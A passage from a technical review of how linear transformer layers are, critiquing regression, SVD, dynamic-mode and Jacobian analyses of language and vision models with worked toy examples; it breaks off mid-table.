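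Large coordinates can also make a layer look less linear than it is. When Whipp trained a matrix for GPT-2's layer 1 by gradient descent, the matrix scored only 0.25 after 3,000 steps and took about 50,000 steps to converge. Solving for the matrix exactly gave a score of 0.95. Gradient descent is slow here because the activations vary far more in some directions than in others.

Whipp then tested whether the part that the matrix misses is a simple product of inputs, by adding 16 product terms to the best-fit map. The median gain was below 0.01 and the largest 0.13, and the gain had no correlation with how much the linear fit had missed. This does not rule out a quadratic function with many more terms. (A full quadratic in 768 inputs has almost 300,000 for each output.)

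TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 2,048 dimensions, seemed far less linear. The two MLPs that Whipp tested scored only 0.04 to 0.07, and in both, the matrix predicted the median coordinate worse than that coordinate's mean would have. A shortage of tokens could explain part of this, because overfitting multiplies the held-out error by about n/(n − d) for n tokens and d dimensions. If Whipp fitted TinyLlama on 12,000 tokens, as in the survey of the small models, a true score of 0.2 would come out at about 0.04.

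### Changes during training and the cosine regulariser

Razzhigaev and colleagues also found that the layer score fell gradually during pretraining in every model whose intermediate checkpoints they examined. During fine-tuning, the score of the update rose in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. The increases ranged from 0.004 to 0.38, with a median of about 0.06. The three largest came from OPT models fine-tuned on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

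They describe fine-tuning as reversing the trend of pretraining, but the two results concern different quantities, because only the pretraining score includes the skip connection. That layer score can fall because updates grow relative to the residual stream, even if the updates stay equally linear. For example, if the update's own score stays at 0.7 while the output's variance falls from 26 to 10 times the update's variance, the layer score falls from 0.988 to 0.97.

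Their most surprising result comes from a regulariser, an extra penalty added to the training objective:

λ Σ (1 − cos(h_i, h_{i−1}))

The sum runs over adjacent layers, and the penalty is zero if an activation keeps its direction from layer to layer. They pretrained small models of the Mistral type on simple stories and textbook passages, with and without the penalty. The regularised models had lower linearity scores at every layer and did somewhat better:

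| Model | Average on SuperGLUE language tasks | GPT-4's grade for story completions |
|---|---|---|
| 150M | 41.1 | 4.86 |
| 150M, cosine penalty | 42.8 | 5.44 |
| 650M | 43.3 | 5.39 |
| 650M, cosine penalty | 46.1 | 6.08 |

With a penalty on the squared distance between adjacent activations, the smaller model scored 41.6 or 40.6 on the language tasks, depending on the penalty's strength. The gains are weak evidence that nonlinearity helps. Several tasks have only two possible answers, so guessing gets about half right. The 650M model rose from 48.5 to 57.5 on BoolQ but fell from 51.1 to 50.0 on a word-meaning task, and the results include no repeated runs. The penalty may also have helped for reasons unrelated to linearity.

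Pulling adjacent activations together made layers less linear, which seems odd. Razzhigaev and colleagues hypothesize that the model compensates with stronger nonlinear processing. There may be less to explain, because they specify in their conclusion that linearity fell for the layers without the skip connection, and a small update can be as nonlinear as a large one. For example, |h|/30 and |h|/3 both score 0 on a symmetric population. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a layer that multiplies each activation by that activation's length keeps every direction the same and incurs no cosine penalty, even though it is not linear. The squared-distance penalty would discourage such a layer.

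### CAST and the spectrum of the fitted matrix

Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, study the fitted matrix itself. They run 2,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through three decoders (GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B) and one encoder (RoBERTa). After centring the activations, they compute

T = H_i⁺ H_{i+1}

where H_i is the table of activations at layer i and H_i⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. They don't test the fit on held-out text, but with passages of 100 to 512 tokens there are at least 200,000 tokens for at most 2,048 dimensions, so overfitting should add no more than about 0.01 to a score.

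They take the SVD of T and compute six measures:

- effective rank, here a count of the singular values above a cutoff, by default 1/100,000 of the largest
- spectral decay rate, the slope at which the logarithms of the singular values fall
- transformation entropy, −Σ p log p with p = σ/Σσ
- anisotropy index, the gap between the largest and smallest singular values divided by their mean
- information concentration, the Gini coefficient of the singular values (a standard measure of inequality)
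- residual norm, the length of the prediction error divided by the length of the output

In GPT-2, the rank falls sharply at layer 3 and then recovers. The third column below is the exponential of the transformation entropy, which is how Roy and Vetterli originally defined effective rank. The last column is one minus the squared residual norm, assuming the published norms are percentages.

| Layer | Singular values above the cutoff | Rank from entropy | Residual norm | Share explained |
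|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 740 | 645 | 8.9% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 323 | 321 | 15.3% | 0.98 |
| 6 | 419 | 416 | 18.5% | 0.97 |
| 9 | 628 | 614 | 25.4% | 0.94 |
| 11 | 756 | 713 | 38.4% | 0.85 |

Fernando and Guitchounts describe these maps as explaining only about 62% of the outputs of deeper layers. They don't derive the figure, but it matches 100% minus the 38.4% residual norm of GPT-2's last layer. Because the residual norm is a ratio of lengths and variance explained depends on squared lengths, the maps explain 85% of the variance for the last layer and between 91% and 99% for the other layers.

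These shares are not comparable with the 0.99 reported by Razzhigaev and colleagues. Fu and colleagues take their activations "after layer normalization but before residual connections", which could mean either each layer's output before it is added to the stream or the normalised stream that enters the next component. In the second case, the skip connections of earlier layers still help the fit. The singular values make the second case more likely. At layer 3 the count and the entropy-based rank are almost equal, which happens only if the 323 counted singular values are nearly equal, as they would be for an identity matrix restricted to 323 directions.

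Fu and colleagues interpret the fall and recovery of rank as a bottleneck, in which decoders compress information in the middle layers and expand it again for the prediction. Among the decoders, the pattern is clearest in GPT-2. Fu and colleagues call the compression moderate in Llama and mild in DeepSeek. RoBERTa's rank stays high throughout.

The rank may not describe the layer at all. In a comparison of estimation methods, the pseudoinverse gave an error of 0.0007 and an effective rank of 43.9, whereas ridge regression, which penalises large entries, gave 0.0011 and 86.8. Fu and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the pseudoinverse. But the two matrices predict almost equally well and one has about twice the rank of the other, so the data may not determine the rank. Directions in which activations barely vary contribute little to the error, yet each counts as much as any other towards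 the rank. The rank also depends on the cutoff, and in a separate test it ranged from 64 to 507 for GPT-2's layer 3.

The pseudoinverse could itself cause the drop in rank. Software that computes it usually discards input directions whose singular values fall below a cutoff, set as a fraction of the largest. If a few coordinates become very large, more directions fall below the cutoff, and the rank of T drops even if the layer compresses nothing. GPT-2's rank drops at about the depth where Salfati found that two directions hold 90% of the variance. But Fu and colleagues don't report the cutoff they used, and the normalisation may shrink the large coordinates before the pseudoinverse is computed, so this is only a possibility.

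Fu and colleagues also fitted a nonlinear map by passing the activations through random cosine functions and fitting a matrix between the results. The relative errors were lower and the ranks stayed high at all depths, which they take as a sign of rich nonlinear structure. But this matrix predicts cosines of the output rather than the output itself, so the two errors are not on the same scale. The rank also depends heavily on the number of cosine functions, rising from 49 with 50 functions to about 4,725 with 10,000. They used a kernel-based measure of similarity to divide the layers into three groups, which they call feature extraction, compression and specialisation. They conclude that the middle layers are the most nonlinear, but GPT-2's residual norm is highest in the last layer.

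### Maps that jump to the last layer

Researchers were fitting linear maps across many layers before the 0.99 result appeared. This work started from the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens decodes a middle layer's activation with the model's own output matrix, in effect treating all the later layers as the identity matrix. *Jump to Conclusions* (Din et al., 2023) instead uses a matrix fitted by regression from the earlier layer to the later one. The tuned lens (Belrose, Furman et al., 2023) learns a matrix and an offset for each layer.

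Unlike the other fits in this section, the tuned lens is trained to minimise the mismatch between its decoded prediction and the model's final prediction, so a huge coordinate with no influence on the next token does not affect the fit. Good performance shows that a linear map can recover much of the final prediction from a middle layer, but not that the layers in between act linearly, because the map can use anything that correlates with what they will compute. Fu and colleagues ran the tuned lens on their four models and found that the uncertainty of its predictions fell steadily with depth in all of them, without the fall and recovery seen in rank.

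The Jacobian lens, a recent alternative, uses averaged derivatives instead of training. Salfati trained prediction heads, each a normalisation followed by a matrix, at three depths of Mistral 7B. The table shows the share of tokens for which each head's top prediction matched the full model's.

| Layer | Model's own head | Trained head |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

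Even with only four layers left to run, the trained head disagreed with the full model on half of the tokens. A linear map could probably do better, since Salfati trained each head for only 500 steps on about 8,000 tokens, and Whipp found that such training can converge slowly. A longer run on 866,000 tokens, with three models, raised agreement to between 35% and 53%. In those experiments, heads trained to predict the actual next token did better than heads trained to match the full model's probabilities, the objective used for the tuned lens.

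## Singular value decomposition of activations across depth

Regression fits a matrix to a layer by pairing each activation before the layer with the corresponding activation after it. A matrix can also be built from the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the activations at each layer. The SVD describes the activations as a cloud with axes and widths, and the matrix records how that cloud rotates and stretches between layers. Because this method doesn't pair individual activations, the matrix can describe the cloud perfectly and still map every activation in it incorrectly.

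### Lines of Thought

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran between 3,000 and 14,000 of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 dimensions. They kept only the last token's activation, because the model predicts the next token from it. For each layer they collected these activations as the columns of a table M and computed

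M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are the activation basis, Σ holds the singular values, and each column of V lists where the chunks lie along one axis.

The activations of different chunks stay close together as they pass through the model. Within a layer, their singular values span several orders of magnitude. These values grow from layer to layer, so the cloud of activations stretches. The first four singular directions rotate only slightly between neighbouring layers, but these rotations add up to a large one over the full depth.

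To count the directions that matter for the model's predictions, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the part of the activation along the first K axes after each layer. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones using the KL divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions. At K = 256, the divergence was about 10% of its average value for unrelated inputs. They conclude that the activations follow a surface of about 256 dimensions, which is curved because the 256 directions change with depth.

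Testing predictions is better than counting large singular values, since a direction with little variance can still matter for the next token. But the model may use more than the 256 directions kept in the test. Sarfati and colleagues describe truncating the last token's activation while attention still reads the full vectors of the other 49 tokens, so attention can restore some of the removed information at the next layer. A tenth of the divergence between unrelated inputs could also be enough to change the most likely token.

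### Prediction by rotation and stretch

The slow turning suggested a way to predict an activation τ layers ahead:

x(t+τ) = R(t+τ) Λ(t,τ) R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w(t,τ)

R(t) is the basis U at layer t, and Λ is a diagonal matrix with entries σᵢ(t+τ)/σᵢ(t). The formula takes the activation's coordinates along the axes at layer t, multiplies each by the corresponding ratio, and uses the results as coordinates along the axes at layer t+τ. The vector w is the remaining error. Sarfati and colleagues compare this to treating the cloud as an elastic solid in which every point keeps its neighbours, and they don't expect a layer to be that simple.

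They report close agreement "at the ensemble level" between predicted and true positions, and the two clouds of points overlap in plots. They also trained a linear classifier to tell true activations from predicted ones. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 46% to 49% for predictions one layer ahead and at most 61% for predictions further ahead.

### What the construction guarantees

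Much of this agreement is automatic. Applying the map to the whole table at layer t, and marking the later layer with a prime, gives

U′ Σ′ Σ⁻¹ Uᵀ · U Σ Vᵀ = U′ Σ′ Vᵀ

The true later table is U′ Σ′ V′ᵀ. The two tables have the same axes and singular values, so they have the same second moments (the average products of pairs of coordinates), whatever the layers do to individual activations. The map would stay the same even if the chunks at the later layer were shuffled so that each activation was paired with one from a different chunk.

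Suppose a layer sends (2, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (2, 0), and these two points are the whole population. The cloud is the same before and after the layer, so its axes and its singular values, 2 and 1, are also the same. The SVD summary is therefore the identity matrix, which would leave each point in place, but each point actually moves by √5. The matrix [0 2; 0.5 0] reproduces this layer exactly, and regression without an offset would find it, so the error does not come from nonlinearity.

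Both matrices reproduce the second moments, but so does every matrix of the form U′ Σ′ Q Σ⁻¹ Uᵀ, where Q is any rotation or reflection, so the second moments do not determine which matrix to use. The construction picks Q = I, which assumes that an activation's position along the third axis, for example, is the same at both layers when measured relative to the cloud's width along that axis.

The error of the map measures how badly that assumption fails:

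total squared error = 2 Σ σ′ᵢ² (1 − cᵢ), with cᵢ = vᵢ · v′ᵢ

Here cᵢ compares the chunks' positions along axis i at the two layers. It is 1 if the chunks keep their relative positions and 0 if the old positions are unrelated to the new ones. At cᵢ = 0.5, the map does no better along that axis than predicting zero for every chunk, and at cᵢ = 0 its error is twice as large. Both axes in the swap example have cᵢ = 0, so the total error is 10, twice the squared size of the outputs.

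The classifier's near-failure is therefore weak evidence for the model. If the chunks also have nearly the same coordinate along the first axis, as they do in a tight bundle, the predicted and true clouds have the same second moments and almost the same mean. A linear classifier can then barely separate them, however wrong the individual predictions are. In the swap example the two clouds are identical, so no classifier could separate them.

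When axes have similar singular values, a small change in the activations can also turn those axes a long way. Suppose a cloud of activations has second moments [1.01 0; 0 1], and a layer changes them to [1.01 0.01; 0.01 1]. This requires moving each point by only about half a percent of its length, but the axes turn by 32 degrees. The SVD map turns every activation with the axes, so its predictions miss by about 55% of the activation's length. In 1,024 dimensions, many neighbouring singular values are likely to be close, so the other axes may turn quickly even though the first four turn slowly. An SVD also doesn't determine the sign of each axis, so the map needs a rule for matching signs between layers. Sarfati and colleagues don't state one, and a wrong choice sends predictions to the opposite side of the cloud.

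### The error as noise

Sarfati and colleagues found that the coordinates of w are close to Gaussian, have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other. They fitted the variance with

Var(wᵢ) = α exp(λ(t+τ)), with α ≈ 0.64 and λ ≈ 0.18

so it grows by about 20% per layer. The zero mean follows almost automatically from the matching means of the two clouds.

The variance depends on the layer being predicted but not on the starting layer. If the map captures what layers do, a prediction from one layer back should be much better than one from ten layers back. The result would be less surprising if most of the cᵢ are already close to 0 after a single layer. The error along those axes would then be about 2 Σ σ′ᵢ², which depends only on the later layer's activations and grows as they spread out with depth. Comparing the variance of w with the variance of the activations at the same layer would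 test this explanation, but they don't report it.

Nor can w be noise that is independent of the predicted position x̃. The predicted and true activations have the same average squared length, so

E‖x̃ + w‖² = E‖x̃‖², and therefore 2 E[x̃ · w] = −E‖w‖²

The error is negatively correlated with the prediction, so adding independent noise of the same size would make the cloud of points too wide. A least-squares regression avoids this because its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions.

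The continuous version of the model nevertheless uses independent noise. It treats depth as a continuous time, as if activations also had positions between layers:

dx = (Ṙ Rᵀ + R Ṡ Rᵀ) x dt + √(αλ exp(λt)) dW

A dot marks a rate of change, S is a diagonal matrix of the logarithms of the singular values, and W is Brownian motion, which adds a random push at every instant. The first term inside the brackets rotates the cloud and the second stretches it. Physicists call this a Langevin equation. The related Fokker–Planck equation gives the density of the whole cloud instead of single paths, but solving it in 1,024 dimensions takes too much computation, so Sarfati and colleagues simulated ten random paths from each activation at layer 12 up to layer 16. The simulated clouds resembled the true ones in the plane of the first two axes and in the plane of the third and fourth.

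The noise in this equation differs from the noise they measured. The prediction error must shrink to zero as τ does, because the map at τ = 0 is the identity, but the fitted variance of w does not. They avoid this conflict in their derivation by using only the increase in variance with depth. If we ignore any stretching of the noise as it passes through the layers, the equation then produces about 16% of the measured variance after one layer and 51% after four. The simulated clouds are therefore less inflated than they would be with the full noise, and any remaining excess would be hard to see in the widest four directions.

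### Other models and controls

Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern, but the variance grew faster (λ ≈ 0.27). The reported α of −5.4 would make the variance negative, so it may be the logarithm of α, which would make α about 0.0045. The noise statistics for this model come from 1,000 chunks in 4,096 dimensions, so at least 3,096 directions have a singular value of zero, and Λ is undefined along them.

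Mistral 7B and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 fit the pattern except at their last layer, where the errors are much larger than expected. All models also deviate in the first few layers. Sarfati and colleagues suspect fine-tuning could be responsible, because it might affect the outermost layers most, but they leave the question open. Salfati's regression fits, however, gave the last layer of Mistral 7B the highest linearity score of all its layers, 0.93 for the update alone. These results are compatible because a layer can be exactly linear and still rearrange activations in a way that the SVD map predicts incorrectly.

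The controls are more informative about training than about linearity. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the activations move along straight, almost parallel paths and keep their neighbours. When only layers 13 to 24 have random weights, the activations stay near their position at layer 12 and diffuse around it. The fully random model does not follow the noise law for w, since its errors are far from Gaussian and their variance does not grow in the same way. But its activations keep their neighbours, as the elastic-solid picture describes, so its failure to follow the noise law is not evidence that its layers are less linear.

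Chunks of random tokens took a path similar to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two groups at every layer. A summary computed on *Walden* therefore describes a particular kind of text, and tests would be needed to show how well its axes suit code, dialogue or another language.

### The mean and a few large coordinates

Sarfati and colleagues do not mention subtracting the mean before the SVD. Without that step, the first axis tends to point towards the mean, however the activations differ from one another. For example, if a cloud of points has mean (10, 0), variance 1 along x and variance 9 along y, its second moments are 101 along x and 9 along y. The first axis is then x, with 92% of the total second moment, although the points differ mostly along y. In their experiment, the mean includes the vector that GPT-2 adds to mark position 50, which is the same for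 every chunk. They left the leading singular values out of their plot for clarity because those values are so large.

Since all chunks have nearly the same coordinate along the first axis, an uncentred map can use that coordinate in place of the missing offset to carry the mean from one layer to the next. However, an uncentred score, like Salfati's, includes credit for predicting the mean.

A few very large coordinates can similarly dominate an SVD. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as extreme, nearly constant values that occur in the same few coordinates, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. They can be a thousand to a million times larger than typical values, according to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025). *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they first appear at one layer, after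 which the first token's activation points in almost the same direction for every input.

One such token can drastically change a dimension count. Suppose 50 tokens have perpendicular activations of length 1, so that the effective rank is 50. If one grows to length 100 while the other 49 stay the same, it accounts for 99.5% of the total squared length, and the effective rank falls to 1.05. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* concludes that such tokens are the main reason the entropy of the singular values drops in the middle layers of language models and later recovers. A drop in rank across a prompt's tokens therefore need not mean that the model compresses its information about each token. Sarfati and colleagues avoid the first token's massive activation by using only the fiftieth token, but delimiters at the end of a chunk could still have one.

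Ordinary tokens can have dominant coordinates too. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five dimensions drove the variability of similarity scores between token vectors, and that removing a single one often completely changed which pairs counted as similar. The models' behaviour did not depend on these dimensions to the same degree. The paper recommends standardising the vectors, which rescales the dimensions so that no single one dominates. An SVD of the standardised vectors gives different axes, because an SVD depends on the scale of each coordinate.

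### Smooth curves from random walks

Principal component analysis (PCA), which is an SVD of centred data, is also a common way to plot the path of one activation through all layers. The plot may look orderly even if the path is not. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk whose steps are independent and have mean zero. They wanted to understand the path of a network's weights during training, but the mathematics applies to any path.

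Independent steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of two positions depends only on how many steps they share. The principal components of such a path are cosine waves in time. For a long walk of n steps, component k explains this share of the variance:

6 / (π²k²)

The first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The position along component k after t steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A walk with no preferred direction therefore looks like a smooth arc in a two-dimensional space. If the walk has a constant drift, the first component captures the drift, and the others behave as before.

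Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, which has far more dimensions than the model has layers, so we should expect PCA to show a smooth low-dimensional curve even if the updates are unrelated. This effect applies to decompositions that pool activations from different depths, so it does not explain the bases found by Sarfati and colleagues, who computed a separate SVD for each layer.

### Dynamic Mode Decomposition in vision transformers

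Dynamic Mode Decomposition (DMD) fits one matrix to all the steps of a path, and it keeps the pairing of each state with its successor. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, applied it to DINOv2-Giant, a transformer that processes images. It has a token for each patch of the image, a class token that gathers information about the whole image, and four register tokens with no image content of their own. They averaged the activations within each of the three groups at every layer and rescaled each average to length 1. They then placed the states of all layers but the last in X₁ and their successors in X₂, took the SVD X₁ = U Σ Vᵀ, and kept its ten largest singular values:

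A = X₂ V₁₀ Σ₁₀⁻¹ U₁₀ᵀ

This is a least-squares map without an offset, restricted to ten input directions. With two directions kept, DMD would find the correct matrix for the swap example, which has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The −1 eigenvalue corresponds to the alternation, which the SVD summary doesn't show.

The magnitude of each eigenvalue of A determines how much a pattern of movement shrinks per layer, and the eigenvalue's angle in the complex plane determines how much the pattern rotates. Jacobs and colleagues found eigenvalues just inside the unit circle and close to the positive real axis, so contraction was weak and rotation was slow. The class token's eigenvalues were closest to 1, while the patch average's were the most spread out and corresponded to the strongest contraction.

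A skip connection alone can produce much of this. Suppose each layer adds a random perpendicular update of length 0.2 to a unit vector, then rescales the result to length 1. Across many such vectors, the best linear prediction of the next state is the current state divided by √1.04, so every eigenvalue is about 0.98. This looks like weak contraction even though the updates have no structure. The differences between token groups are harder to explain this way, unless the groups' updates differ in size.

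Jacobs and colleagues do not report the error of A's predictions, and they fit A to little data. The path has far fewer states than dimensions, so a matrix that used every direction of X₁ would reproduce it exactly, as in a regression with too few tokens. A single matrix for all depths is also hard to reconcile with their finding that depth divides into phases, with abrupt changes of behaviour at the boundaries. Their main result, that two blocks applied repeatedly can approximate a 12-layer model, concerns nonlinear blocks. A also describes only the average of the patches, and individual patches may behave differently.

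They also measured how directions converge, using the cosine between each state and the final one. For a random walk, this cosine after ℓ of L steps is about √(ℓ/L), which is 0.71 halfway and 0.95 at 90% of the depth. A rise towards 1 is therefore not evidence of an attractor. But the measured curves are S-shaped, unlike the random walk's, so a random walk cannot fully explain them.

Jacobs and colleagues found that the changes between layers become low-dimensional late in the model. They computed the change in each token's rescaled activation from one layer to the next, and both the stable rank and the effective rank of the matrix of changes fell to about six in the final phase, though they define only the stable rank. Over the same layers, the patches' changes became more aligned with their mean. These two findings overlap. If the changes have equal length and an average cosine of κ with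 their mean, the stable rank cannot exceed 1/κ², so an average cosine of 0.41 already limits it to six. Much of the low rank could therefore come from a shift common to all patches, and the differences between patches could still be spread over many directions.

### How much the paths bend

Sarfati and his co-authors returned to the subject in a later conference talk. In *Large Language Models Think in Curved Space*, Liu, Sarfati and colleagues apply the method to various models and conclude that models pass through distinct stages of learning. Others have measured how much a token's path bends, but disagree on whether it bends more or less than expected by chance.

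*The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures* (2025) divides the length of a token's path by the direct distance between its ends, and compares this ratio with that of random paths made of unit steps. In BERT-large, an encoder with 24 layers, the ratio was 10.07, compared with 4.72 for the random paths. The other models' ratios were also higher than those of their random paths. By contrast, Aubry and colleagues found straighter paths in language models, with an average line-shape score of 4.25, compared with the 5.7 that 32 perpendicular steps would give.

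The measures differ in ways that could account for this. Aubry and colleagues rescale every update to length 1. They also found that the distance between successive activations grows exponentially with depth in trained language models, and this growth alone lowers an unscaled ratio. For 32 perpendicular steps, the ratio is 5.7 if the steps are equal but 3.3 if each is 20% longer than the last. In BERT, a high ratio is likely even without systematic turning, because the model normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP part. This keeps activations within a limited region, so the path gets longer with every layer while the distance between its ends cannot grow much. An unbounded random walk is therefore a poor baseline for such a model.

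Two random steps in a high-dimensional space are about 90 degrees apart, so the turning angles of 41 to 48 degrees that Pandey and colleagues measured on reasoning prompts indicate paths much straighter than chance. In their three models, the sharpest turns came between about 20% and 45% of the depth. Simple rewordings produced smaller turns than reasoning prompts, which they interpret as a sign that reasoning requires harder computation, but their averaging over tokens allows another explanation. In a short prompt, a massive activation at the first token can dominate the average, and its path is nearly the same for every input. If the rewordings were shorter than the reasoning prompts, they would seem to bend less for that reason alone. One figure caption also refers to "mock data", which is another reason to wait for a replication.

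*Curved Inference* (2025) measures curvature in the full activation space instead of a projection, which avoids the arcs that PCA creates. In two decoders with 1 to 3 billion parameters, curvature often spiked on morally or emotionally charged prompts. It is unknown whether the curvature contributes to the output, and the paper proposes testing this by editing or removing the computation at the layers where curvature peaks.

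## Exact Jacobians of single layers, averaged over inputs

Regression and singular value decomposition (SVD) both build a matrix from observed activations, whereas a layer's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives, describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. In May 2026, Fernando and Guitchounts published Jacobians for every layer of three language models. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, and Gemma 4 E4B has 42 layers and 2,560 dimensions. For OLMo, they compared three pretraining checkpoints: step 0 (random weights), step 471,000, and step 1.41 million (the final step). They attribute properties present at step 0 to the architecture and those that appear later to training.

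### Per-input and averaged quantities

They ran 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 through each model, recorded the last token's activation at every layer, and computed that layer's Jacobian at that activation. Some of their results are for individual Jacobians, and others are for the mean over all 1,000 passages.

The condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is computed for each individual matrix. In Llama its median is about a million in layers 0 to 4, falls to between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5 to 19, and rises again to between 100,000 and a million in layers 20 to 31. Fernando and Guitchounts find that the smallest singular value causes most of this U-shape, so the outer layers nearly erase at least one direction but need not distort most directions. For example, a matrix with 4,095 singular values of 1 and one of 0.000001 has a condition number of a million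 and an effective rank of 4,095.

The eigenvalues and the self-alignment score described below come from the mean Jacobian, and the Henrici departure presumably does too, since it requires eigenvalues. Fernando and Guitchounts don't report how far the individual Jacobians lie from their mean, so their results don't show how well the mean describes any one input. That distance would test whether a layer has a constant Jacobian. They could have computed it with little extra computation, since they already had all of these matrices and the mean squared distance is the average squared size of the individual Jacobians minus the squared size of their mean.

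### A single token without context

The Jacobians are exact, but for a layer that processes the last token alone. In one attention head, let a_j be the weight that the last token gives to token j, and let M be the matrix that the head applies to each normalised vector. The head's output is Σ a_j M norm(h_j), and its derivative with respect to the last token's vector h is

a_last M D + Σ M norm(h_j) (∂a_j/∂h)ᵀ

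where D is the derivative of the normalisation. The first term is the change in what the token reads from itself. The second is the change in how much it reads from each token.

With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the second term vanishes and the first has its largest possible size. If the token would normally give itself a weight of 0.05, the isolated layer overstates the first term twentyfold. The MLP receives the sum of h and the attention output, so without the other tokens its Jacobian is also evaluated at an input that the model never produced on that passage.

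Keeping the context would have left the matrices the same size. In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so changing the last token affects no other token, and the Jacobian in context is still 4,096 by 4,096. Aubry and colleagues already compute matrices of this kind for the layer update.

### Non-normality across depth

Self-alignment measures whether a layer's strongest inputs and outputs share the same directions. Take the 64 input directions that the mean Jacobian amplifies most, as the columns of V, and the 64 output directions to which it sends them, as the columns of U:

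self-alignment = ‖VᵀU‖² / 64

The score is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and about 64/4,096, or 0.016, if they are unrelated. In Llama, the score rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the Henrici departure falls from 0.91 to 0.47 over the same layers. Fernando and Guitchounts describe this as a sweep from rotation to symmetry.

"Rotation" is a confusing name for the early layers, because a rotation matrix is normal and has a Henrici departure of 0. The toy layer's mean Jacobian, [1 0; 0.5 1], is non-normal, although both its eigenvalues are real. Low self-alignment means that a layer reads from some directions and writes to others. The toy layer, for example, reads from x and writes to y.

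The skip connection alone could produce the rise in self-alignment, since the identity matrix sends every direction to itself. In the toy layer, the self-alignment of the strongest direction is 0.94 with the identity and 0 without it. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore repeated the measurement on R = J − I, the Jacobian of the layer update. In Llama, its self-alignment stays below about 0.20 at every depth. This seems to show that the skip connection is the explanation, although they say the result rules it out. If the updates never become symmetric, the symmetry of the whole layer has to come from the identity. They also report that ‖R‖/‖J‖ falls from 0.963 to 0.518 as the identity comes to dominate.

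The Schur decomposition makes the size of this effect explicit. It writes a matrix as

J = Q(Λ + N)Q*

where Q is a complex rotation, Q* reverses it, Λ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal, and N has entries only above the diagonal. N is zero for a normal matrix, and the Henrici departure equals ‖N‖/‖J‖. Subtracting the identity changes only the diagonal, so the layer and its update have the same N, and

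Henrici(update) = Henrici(layer) · ‖J‖/‖R‖

If the published figures refer to the same layers, the departure of the update alone barely changes, from 0.91/0.963 = 0.94 to 0.47/0.518 = 0.91. Almost all of the fall from 0.91 to 0.47 would then come from the update's Jacobian shrinking relative to the identity.

Normalisation is a likely cause of the shrinking. In Llama, the attention part of the update depends on the direction of h but hardly on its length, so doubling h halves that part's Jacobian. Activations grow with depth, which tends to shrink the update's Jacobian while the identity stays the same. Averaging adds to the effect because it leaves the identity unchanged but shrinks any part of the Jacobian that varies between inputs. If half the inputs have the Jacobian [1 0; 1 1] and the other half have [1 0; −1 1], each matrix has a Henrici departure of 0.58, but their mean is the identity,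 with a departure of 0.

The average self-alignment in each third of the models shows what training changes (the thirds are of unequal size):

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, final | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

After the first few layers, untrained OLMo's averaged Jacobians are nearly symmetric, with eigenvalues tightly clustered around 1, as expected if the identity dominates. Training lowers the score at every layer, most in the middle ones. Gemma's score drops to 0.0003 at layer 9, far below the 0.025 that unrelated subspaces would give in 2,560 dimensions. That layer's strongest inputs and outputs are therefore closer to perpendicular than chance would predict.

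Fernando and Guitchounts also measured whether the strongest outputs of one layer match the strongest inputs of the next. In Llama and Gemma, the average overlap was no higher than chance, though it rose at the last layer. In the final OLMo checkpoint, the overlap between successive updates was 3.8 times the chance level but only 0.06. Aubry and colleagues measure something different, which they call coupling: whether the singular vectors of one layer's Jacobian also fit another layer's. Layers can be fully coupled without any overlap between one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs. For example, if every update in a stack of toy layers reads x and writes to y, the updates all have the same singular vectors, but none reads what the previous one wrote.

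### Complex eigenvalues and the random baseline

In every model and at every layer, about 98% of the mean Jacobian's eigenvalues are complex. Each complex-conjugate pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix both rotates and stretches vectors. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers "route information through coupled rotational modes at every depth".

A random matrix would give nearly the same percentage. *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix are Real?* (Edelman, Kostlan and Shub, 1993) proves that an n × n matrix of independent Gaussian numbers has about √(2n/π) real eigenvalues on average. For n = 4,096 that is 51, which leaves 98.7% complex. For Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, the complex share is 98.4%. The skip connection doesn't change the count, because adding the identity adds 1 to every eigenvalue and leaves its imaginary part the same.

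The percentage also changes little when a random matrix becomes more symmetric. Byun, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Real eigenvalues of elliptic random matrices*, give the expected number of real eigenvalues when each entry has a correlation τ with its mirror image across the diagonal:

√( (2n/π) · (1 + τ)/(1 − τ) )

For n = 4,096, this gives:

| Correlation τ | Real eigenvalues | Complex share |
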